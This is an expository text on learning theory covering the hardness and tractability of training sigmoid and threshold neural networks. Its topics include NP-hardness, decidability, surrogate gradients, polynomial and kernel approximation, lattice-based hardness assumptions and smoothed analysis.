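The XOR network shows why the error is not convex. With large enough weights, its total log loss on the four inputs is close to zero. Swapping its two hidden neurons, together with their output weights, doesn't change its outputs. If the error were convex, the average of the two sets of weights would also have a loss close to zero. But in the average, both hidden neurons have the same weights, so they act as a single neuron and the network can accept only a half-plane, everything or nothing. It therefore mislabels at least one of the four inputs, and each mislabelled input has a log loss of at least ln 2, about 0.69.

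Fitting sigmoid neurons is also hard in the worst case for algorithms that don't use gradients. Blum and Rivest had left open whether their hardness result for two hidden neurons extends to sigmoids. In 1997 Lee Jones partly answered this by proving that it is NP-hard to fit a network with two sigmoid hidden neurons and a weighted-sum output to given data. In 2002 Jiří Šíma proved that it is NP-hard to bring the squared error close to its minimum even for a single sigmoid neuron.

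Šíma's result doesn't conflict with the convexity of the log loss, because weights that minimise the log loss need not minimise another loss or the number of misclassified points. A single point far on the wrong side of the boundary can add more to the log loss than several points just on the wrong side, so the weights that minimise it may misclassify those several points to reduce the error on the distant one.

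### Is exact fitting decidable?

It is not known whether an algorithm can always determine if suitable weights exist for a sigmoid network. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (Hankala, Hannula and colleagues, 2023) studies the general problem of deciding, for a given network layout, finite set of examples and measure of error, whether any real-valued weights and biases keep the total error within a given bound.

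For ReLU neurons, the problem is as hard as the existential theory of the reals, which is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with whole-number coefficients has a real solution. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, explain that its difficulty lies between NP and PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. An algorithm can therefore solve the problem, though it may take a very long time.

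For sigmoid neurons, the equations also contain exponentials. Hankala and colleagues prove that the training problem is decidable exactly if there is an algorithm for such systems. One direction is straightforward, because we can write each neuron's output as a formula in the unknown weights. For the other, they turn any system into a training problem:

1. They rewrite the system using only four kinds of equation: x = 1, x + y + z = 0, xy = −1 and x + f(y) = 0, where f is the activation function.
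2. Each unknown becomes the weight of one connection.
3. Each equation becomes an output neuron, and the examples require that neuron to output values that are possible only if the equation holds.

The construction fixes some weights in advance and combines sigmoid neurons with neurons that output their sum unchanged. The equivalence therefore applies to the general problem that allows both, and may not hold for ordinary fully connected layers.

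Alfred Tarski asked in the mid-twentieth century whether statements about real numbers remain decidable when they include the exponential function. The question is still open, and *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) describes a positive answer as a conjecture. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture is that if n complex numbers are linearly independent over the rationals, then at least n of the 2n numbers formed by them and their exponentials are algebraically independent, meaning that no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients equals zero when evaluated at them. *Revisiting the Conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (D'Aquino and Eterović, November 2026) still treats Schanuel's conjecture as unproved.

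The difficulty comes from requiring exact answers. If the error only has to be strictly below the bound, any small enough change to a solution's weights gives another solution, so some solution has rational weights. An algorithm can try all rational weights with increasing precision and will eventually find a solution if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends.

With sine neurons, the training problem is undecidable. The equation sin(πx) = 0 holds only when x is a whole number, and no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions.

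### Networks that are larger than necessary

These hardness results concern networks of a prescribed size, and fitting becomes much easier when the network is very large. Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, consider a network whose last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples:

1. Choose the weights of the hidden layers at random and leave them fixed.
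2. Record the outputs of the last hidden layer for each example. With sigmoid neurons, these lists of outputs will generally be linearly independent.
3. Find the output weights. The network's output is a weighted sum, so a convex loss remains convex in these weights, and linear independence guarantees that some weights give any desired outputs exactly.

With 1,000 examples and 1,000 hidden neurons, the last step amounts to solving 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns.

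This method never uses the sigmoid's slope, so it also works with threshold neurons if their codes for the examples are linearly independent. Rosenblatt's perceptron had a similar design, with random first connections. But a network that can fit any labels this way may predict new examples badly. Livni and colleagues expect networks of this size to overfit in any reasonable setting.

They also tested whether a more moderate excess of neurons helps gradient descent. They generated random inputs in 150 dimensions and labelled them with a random network of 60 hidden neurons. They trained new networks with 60, 120, 240 and 480 hidden neurons on these data by stochastic gradient descent. The larger networks converged much faster. Even the smallest could in principle fit the data perfectly, so the extra neurons helped by making training easier. The experiment used ReLU neurons and artificial data,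 so it is only indirect evidence about sigmoid networks.

### Training networks with hard thresholds

Some applications, such as networks for low-power hardware, need neurons that output only 0 or 1. One option is to train a sigmoid network and then replace its sigmoids with steps, but this can change its classifications. For example, the sigmoid XOR network with λ = 1 rejects (1, 0), while the threshold network with the same weights accepts it.

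The usual alternative is to keep the thresholds during training and change only the gradient. In the forward pass, which computes the network's answer, every neuron applies the step. In the backward pass, which computes the derivatives, a substitute slope g(z) takes the place of the step's zero derivative. Step 3 of the chain rule then becomes

δⱼ = δ · vⱼ · g(zⱼ).

A common choice for g is the slope of a sigmoid, which gives a surrogate gradient. The straight-through estimator instead sets g to 1, sometimes only for sums near zero.

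To see it work, start the XOR network with a wrong bias, so that its first hidden neuron fires when x₁ + x₂ − 1.2 > 0. Both hidden neurons now output 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). No change to the output weights can help, because the output neuron can't distinguish these three inputs. Let g = s′, let δ be the network's answer minus the label, as in the perceptron rule, and use a learning rate of 0.5:

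| After training on | First hidden sum | Second hidden sum | Output sum | Mistakes on the four inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | x₁ + x₂ − 1.20 | x₁ + x₂ − 1.50 | h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1.12x₁ + x₂ − 1.08 | 0.88x₁ + x₂ − 1.62 | h₁ − h₂ | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1.12x₁ + 1.12x₂ − 0.95 | 0.88x₁ + 0.89x₂ − 1.73 | h₁ − h₂ + 0.5 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | 1.12x₁ + 1.12x₂ − 1.05 | 0.88x₁ + 0.89x₂ − 1.67 | h₁ − h₂ | 0 |

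After three corrections, the threshold network computes XOR.

Choosing g involves the same trade-off as choosing λ. If g is narrow, neurons whose sums are far from zero get little or no gradient, so they may never learn. If g is wide, training changes the weights of neurons even when no small change could affect their outputs.

The substitute is also not the gradient of any error function. In a true gradient, the entry for an output weight v₁ changes with a hidden weight at the same rate as that hidden weight's entry changes with v₁. Here the entry for v₁ is δh₁, which small changes to the hidden weights don't affect because h₁ is 0 or 1. The entry for a hidden weight is δ · v₁ · g(z₁) times an input, which does change with v₁. So the standard proof that small enough gradient steps reduce the error doesn't apply to this method.

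## When does a bound on steepness make learning tractable?

A usable gradient doesn't guarantee that training ends at a good classifier. If the steepness of the neurons is bounded, some algorithms come close to the best possible error on every data set, mostly by replacing sigmoids with polynomials. As the bound rises, the problem approaches learning with threshold neurons, which appears to be intractable even for a single neuron when the labels are noisy.

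### One half-space with noisy labels

An agnostic learner must come within ε of the smallest error that any half-space achieves, however the points are labeled. *Learning Halfspaces and Neural Networks with Random Initialization* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2015) cites a result by Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra that even if some half-space mislabels only 1% of the points, it is NP-hard to find one that mislabels at most 49%.

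That result covers only learners that return a half-space. For learners that may return any classifier, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Sridharan (2010), in *Learning Kernel-Based Halfspaces with the Zero-One Loss*, link the problem to intersections. Suppose an intersection of k half-spaces labels the data and rejects a share r of the inputs. At least one of the k half-spaces excludes 1/k or more of the rejected inputs, and it contains all the accepted ones, so its error is at most r(1 − 1/k). Rejecting everything has error 1 − r. The better of these two options always has error at most

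(k − 1)/(2k − 1),

which is 1/3 for two half-spaces and 0.474 for ten. An agnostic learner must do almost as well, so it beats guessing, and boosting turns that advantage into an accurate classifier for the intersection. A fast agnostic learner for one half-space would therefore also learn intersections quickly. This contradicts the lattice assumption of Klivans and Sherstov when k is a power of the dimension n.

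Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, showed that agnostically learning half-spaces is hard if approximating shortest lattice vectors is hard. Under the same assumption, learning still takes about n^(1/ε^(2−β)) steps when the inputs are Gaussian, for any β > 0 and ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. This nearly matches the known bound for statistical query algorithms. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, show that requiring the boundary to pass through the origin doesn't make the problem much easier. If learning with errors takes nearly exponential time, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within 1/(log n)^(1/2+c) of the error of the best such half-space, for any c > 0.

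### Limiting the slope of one neuron

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the goal easier by comparing the learner with sigmoid neurons instead of half-spaces. The inputs and weight vectors have length at most 1, and the neuron outputs

s(4L w·x),

whose slope is at most L. The output is the probability of answering 1, so the neuron's error on an example with label y is |s(4L w·x) − y|. With L = 3, a point on the correct side with |w·x| = 0.1 counts as 0.23 of a mistake. With L = 10 it counts as only 0.018.

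The learner therefore doesn't have to match a half-space whose success depends on points very close to its boundary. If L = ln((2 − ε)/ε)/(4ρ), every point on the correct side and at least ρ from the boundary counts as at most ε/2 of an error. For ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, L is about 7.4. With this L, the learner competes with the best half-space when every point within ρ of its boundary counts as an error.

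About L²/ε² examples are enough, whatever the dimension. If we give N inputs random signs and add them up, the cross terms in the squared length cancel on average, so the sum has typical length at most √N in any number of dimensions. A weight vector of length 1 can therefore correlate with the random signs by at most about 1/√N per example. Applying a function of slope L multiplies this by at most a constant times L, so the neurons can fit pure noise only to about L/√N. A threshold neuron has no such limit, because it outputs 1 for any positive weighted sum, however small.

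For ε = 0.1 and 99% confidence, the explicit bound is about 29,000 examples when L = 3 and 96,000 when L = 10. But it assumes the learner can find the neuron with the smallest error on the sample, which is a non-convex problem.

### From the sigmoid to convex regression

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoid this search by learning from a larger class of functions, for which the problem is convex:

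1. Approximate the sigmoid by a polynomial p, so that p(t) is within ε of s(4Lt) for all t from −1 to 1.
2. Write p(w·x) as a weighted sum of products of the input's coordinates. This makes it linear in the unknown weights.
3. Find the weights that minimise the average absolute difference between the weighted sum and the labels.

The first step uses Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family for approximation on an interval. The required degree depends on where the sigmoid becomes infinite in the complex plane. The denominator 1 + e^(−z) is zero at z = ±iπ, so the nearest such points for s(4Lt) are at distance π/(4L) from the interval. The error falls more slowly with the degree when these points are closer to the interval. Degree 9 is enough for an error of 0.05 when L = 3, and degree 33 is enough when L = 10. No polynomial works for the step function, because any continuous approximation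 to a jump from 0 to 1 has a maximum error of at least 1/2.

Listing all products of up to 33 coordinates would be impossible in high dimensions. A kernel, a function that computes the inner product of two such lists directly, makes this unnecessary. The one used here is

K(x, x′) = 1/(1 − (x·x′)/2) = 1 + (x·x′)/2 + (x·x′)²/4 + …

Each power of x·x′ is the inner product of two lists of coordinate products, so K is the inner product of two infinite lists ψ(x) and ψ(x′). The best weight vector is a linear combination of the lists for the N examples, so the regression has only N unknowns and requires only the values of K.

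The cost depends on the size of the polynomial's coefficients instead of their number. If p(t) = β₀ + β₁t + β₂t² + …, the weight vector's squared length is at most

β₀² + 2β₁² + 4β₂² + ….

Accurate approximations to steep sigmoids have very large coefficients that almost cancel, so the learner must allow squared lengths up to about e^(7L ln(2L/ε)). The number of examples grows in proportion, and the total time is polynomial in

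exp(L log(L/ε)).

For L = 3 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee requires about 2 × 10⁴⁴ examples, although 29,000 contain enough information. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that their constants are far from optimal and recommend choosing the limit on the length by cross-validation, which may give a much smaller value on real data.

Under the same lattice assumption, no algorithm can learn in time polynomial in L, 1/ε and 1/δ. If a half-space on binary inputs has whole-number weights and a bias halfway between two whole numbers, its weighted sum is always at least 1/2 away from zero. If the weights are also polynomial in n, a sigmoid with slope polynomial in n matches the half-space almost exactly. An algorithm with polynomial dependence on L could therefore learn these half-spaces agnostically in polynomial time, and so could learn their intersections, which the assumption rules out.

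Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm that returns a weight vector. It draws a small sample, whose size depends on L/ε and not on the dimension, and randomly guesses the best neuron's weighted sums on these points. It then uses least squares to find weights that match the guess, and tests them on all the data. The running time is polynomial in the number of examples and the dimension but exponential in about L²/ε². They also prove that, unless RP = NP, no randomised algorithm that returns weights can run in time polynomial in 1/ε, even with L = 1. (RP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with one-sided error.) This is consistent with the kernel method's guarantee, because the hardness result concerns a ramp made of straight pieces instead of a sigmoid, and the kernel method doesn't return a neuron.

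### One hidden layer with bounded weights

In a network, limiting the weights limits the steepness. Livni and colleagues require the absolute values of every neuron's weights and bias, including the output neuron's, to add up to at most L. The inputs are zeros and ones, and some network within these limits must have an output sum of at least 1 on accepted points and at most −1 on rejected ones. A bound on the weights means little without such a gap.

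For sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, they prove that learning takes time polynomial in 1/ε and

n^(4L ln(11L² + 1)).

Learning takes time polynomial in n when L is constant. Every hidden sum lies between −L and L, so a polynomial of fixed degree can replace each sigmoid. This turns the network into a polynomial in the inputs that differs from the original output by at most 1/2, and linear programming can find a polynomial with the right sign on each example.

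With L = 3 the exponent is about 55, but the class is so limited that a single half-space can replace the network. Between −3 and 3, the line 0.5 + 0.17z is within 0.07 of s(z). The output weights add up to at most 3, so replacing s with the line in every hidden neuron changes the output sum by at most 0.21, which is too little to change its sign.

L = 10 is enough for XOR. One such network has hidden neurons with sums 4x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 and (20x₁ + 20x₂ − 30)/7, whose outputs h₁ and h₂ feed an output neuron with sum 4.05(h₁ − h₂) − 1.78. The output sum is about −1.35 at (0, 0), 1.00 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and −1.01 at (1, 1). With L = 10, the theorem's exponent is about 280. Livni and colleagues themselves call algorithms of this kind impractical.

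### More hidden layers

Zhang and colleagues extend the result to any fixed number of layers, with bounded weights and inputs scaled to length at most 1. If some network separates the data with output margin γ, their BoostNet algorithm finds one with error ε in time polynomial in n and 1/ε when the depth, the weight bound B and γ are held constant.

The same averaging as in the discriminator lemma shows that, however we weight the examples, some neuron in the separating network's last hidden layer agrees with the labels by at least γ/B on average. The algorithm can therefore train networks with one fewer layer and combine them by boosting, which takes about 16B² ln N/γ² rounds, or about 59,000 for B = 2, γ = 0.1 and N = 10,000 examples.

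Zhang and colleagues tried to learn the parity of five of 50 binary inputs from 25,000 examples, with 10% of the labels flipped. BoostNet succeeded with 50 hidden neurons, while backpropagation on a network of the same shape did no better than guessing.

The running time grows exponentially with 1/γ. For neurons with a ReLU or a piecewise linear activation, Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can run in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/γ, again under the assumption of Klivans and Sherstov.

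### Weights that grow with the dimension

Livni and colleagues also show that a weight bound of order n makes sigmoid networks with one hidden layer as hard to learn as intersections of half-spaces. They take k half-spaces on binary inputs whose sums are always at least 1/2 from zero, and multiply each sum by a constant C before applying the sigmoid. With k = 10 and C = 7, the ten outputs add up to at least 9.70 if all the half-spaces accept the point, and at most 9.03 if any rejects it. An output neuron can separate the two cases with moderate weights and a margin of 1.

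This construction gives hardness with much smaller weights when we apply it to Vardi's intersections of ORs on κ relevant inputs. The hidden weights then grow like κ², and the output weights add up to a constant times 2^κ. Therefore, at the smallest κ that Vardi's result covers, sigmoid networks become hard to learn once the weight bound grows slightly faster than every fixed power of log n.

### What happened to the original assumption

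Livni and colleagues stated their hardness result for any number of hidden neurons that grows with n, however slowly. The result relied on an assumption from *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (2013), by Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz. The assumption concerned random constraint satisfaction problems (CSPs), in which each constraint applies a fixed rule to a few randomly chosen variables. With enough constraints, almost every such problem has no solution. The paper assumed that for certain rules, no fast algorithm can certify that there is no solution, even when the number of constraints is a large power of the number of variables.

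Daniely and colleagues connect this to learning by turning constraints into labelled examples. Some classifier in the class fits the examples if the problem has a solution, but no learner can predict the labels if they are random. A fast learner would therefore distinguish solvable problems from random ones.

The assumption is false. *How to refute a random CSP* (2015), by Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer, gives algorithms that refute it in the cases the learning results rely on, including the result for intersections of four half-spaces. In *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015), Daniely calls the assumption speculative and the main weakness of the earlier approach.

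Weaker assumptions have replaced it, as *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) recounts. If random K-SAT formulas are hard to refute, no polynomial-time algorithm learns ORs of ANDs when the number of ANDs grows faster than log n. Swapping the labels turns an OR of ANDs into an intersection of equally many half-spaces. Under this assumption, sigmoid networks are therefore still hard to learn when the number of hidden neurons grows faster than log n, but the result doesn't cover slower growth. A similar assumption about random XOR formulas implies that agnostic learning of one half-space is hard. The new subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't contradict either assumption, because both concern polynomial time.

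### Labels from a true sigmoid neuron

Steepness matters much less if a sigmoid neuron generates the labels. Suppose each label is 1 with probability s(w·x + b), for some unknown w and b, and 0 otherwise. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved in November 2025 that n/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to find a neuron whose outputs have a mean squared difference of at most ε from the true probabilities. The number of examples doesn't depend on the size of the weights, and the running time is polynomial in the logarithm of that size. The earlier GLMtron algorithm, a variant of the perceptron rule, took time polynomial in the size itself.

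The labels are still noisy, but the noise has average zero at every input. The expected gradient of the log loss,

the average of (s(w·x + b) − y)x,

is therefore zero at the true weights. Because the loss is convex, these weights minimise it. Any other neuron's expected loss is higher by at least twice its mean squared difference from the true probabilities, so getting the loss close to its minimum also gets the probabilities nearly right.

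With arbitrary labels, a few examples far from the boundary can outweigh many close to it in the log loss. Consider a neuron with one weight w and no bias. Let 90% of the examples be at x = 0.1 with label 1, and 10% at x = 1 with label 0. Any positive weight gives an error of 10%, but the log loss is smallest at about w = −0.18, where the error is 90%. No true sigmoid neuron of this kind could produce such data, because one that labels most points at 0.1 as 1 would label an even larger share of the points at 1 as 1.

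To handle steep neurons, Chandrasekaran and colleagues clip the neuron's output to exactly 0 or 1 once its sum is far enough from zero. At a sum of 16, the sigmoid is within about one ten-millionth of 1. With 10,000 examples, clipping at that distance would leave every label unchanged with probability about 99.9%. They minimise the matching loss of the clipped neuron with the ellipsoid algorithm, whose running time depends on the logarithm of the size of the region it searches.

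The activation function must also be increasing. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (Koehler and Wu, 2025) discusses neurons that output a cosine. For inputs of 1 or −1, cos(π(x₁ + x₂)/2) is −1 when the inputs agree and 1 when they differ, so one cosine neuron computes XOR. One cosine or sine neuron can likewise compute the parity of any k of n inputs. No known algorithm learns such parities from noisy labels in n^(o(k)) steps, even though the average label, given the inputs, exactly equals a neuron's output. The cosine isn't increasing, so it has no convex matching loss.

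### When random inputs smooth a threshold neuron

Chandrasekaran and colleagues developed their sigmoid algorithm as a step towards learning half-spaces from uniformly random binary inputs. In some half-spaces, a few inputs have large weights and many have small ones, whose total contribution is nearly Gaussian. The probability of label 1 given only the heavily weighted inputs therefore rises smoothly with their weighted sum, as if a smooth neuron had produced the labels.

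Their algorithm runs in polynomial time even when an adversary corrupts some examples. If the best half-space has error η, it guarantees an error of at most a constant times η^(1/25), plus ε. This bound is weak unless η is tiny, since η^(1/25) is 0.1 when η is 10^(−25). They say the constant 25 might be improved.

Smoothed analysis uses a similar effect for much more general inputs. In 2024 Chandrasekaran, Klivans, Kontonis, Meka and Stavropoulos proposed comparing the learner with the best classifier on slightly perturbed inputs. The learner is trained and tested on unperturbed inputs. The perturbation only weakens the competing classifier, which must give the right label at x + σz, where z is Gaussian noise.

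For a single threshold neuron with a weight vector of length 1, averaging over this noise gives a smooth neuron whose slope is at most about 0.4/σ, or about 4 when σ = 0.1. So for one neuron, perturbing the inputs and limiting the slope are almost the same condition.

In a network, perturbing the inputs removes fine detail from the final answer, but smoothing the hidden neurons can preserve detail that the output neuron then amplifies. For example, two threshold neurons and an output neuron can accept exactly the strip −0.05 < x < 0.05. If we perturb the inputs with σ = 0.1, a point at the centre stays inside the strip with probability 0.38, so the perturbed competitor rejects it most of the time. If we smooth the two hidden neurons instead, the difference between their outputs at the centre is also 0.38, but an output neuron with a threshold of 0.3 still accepts the point.

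### Results with and without perturbed inputs

Koehler and Wu use polynomial regression to prove results both with and without perturbed inputs. With perturbed inputs, the competitor may be any function of k directions in the input space, including every strictly layered threshold network with k neurons in its first hidden layer. Earlier work also had to limit the surface area of the accepted region. Koehler and Wu's results for sigmoid and ReLU neurons don't perturb the inputs. In these results, the competitor is an average of any number of neurons with weight vectors of length 1, and the error is the squared difference from the label.

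The time is roughly n raised to the power shown, up to constants, for inputs whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's:

| Competitor | Inputs perturbed? | Exponent of n |
|---|---|---|
| Any function of k directions | yes | (k log(k/σ) + log(1/ε))/σ² |
| Average of sigmoid neurons | no | (log(1/ε))² |
| Average of ReLU neurons | no | 1/ε² |

All three results depend on how little the function oscillates rapidly, because low-degree polynomials approximate slow oscillations well. Adding Gaussian noise to the inputs multiplies the part of a function with frequency ξ by e^(−σ²ξ²/2). With σ = 0.1, this factor is 0.61 at frequency 10 but less than 0.000004 at frequency 50. The sigmoid needs no added noise because its high frequencies already fall off like e^(−πξ). For a sigmoid of steepness λ, they fall off like e^(−πξ/λ), which is slower when λ is large. The ReLU's high frequencies fall off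 only like 1/ξ² because of its corner.

The results for sigmoid and ReLU networks don't directly bound the number of misclassified points. If a network's output is often close to the threshold, a small squared error can still change many of its classifications.

Smoothing also helps with intersections of k half-spaces when the data have a margin ρ, because small perturbations then rarely move a point across a boundary. Koehler and Wu randomly project the inputs to about log(k/ε)/ρ² dimensions before running the regression. The number of examples needed doesn't depend on the original dimension. It grows exponentially in a power of 1/ρ, but more slowly than exponentially in 1/ε.

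Gaussian noise makes little sense for inputs of zeros and ones. *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Kou and Meka, 2025) instead flips each bit with probability σ. A half-space can then be learned agnostically in time n raised to a fixed power of 1/(σε), for input distributions with light enough tails. Flipping bits affects some half-spaces much more than others. If 100 inputs are all 1 and each flips with probability 1%, their AND remains 1 with probability only 0.37, while their majority almost never changes.
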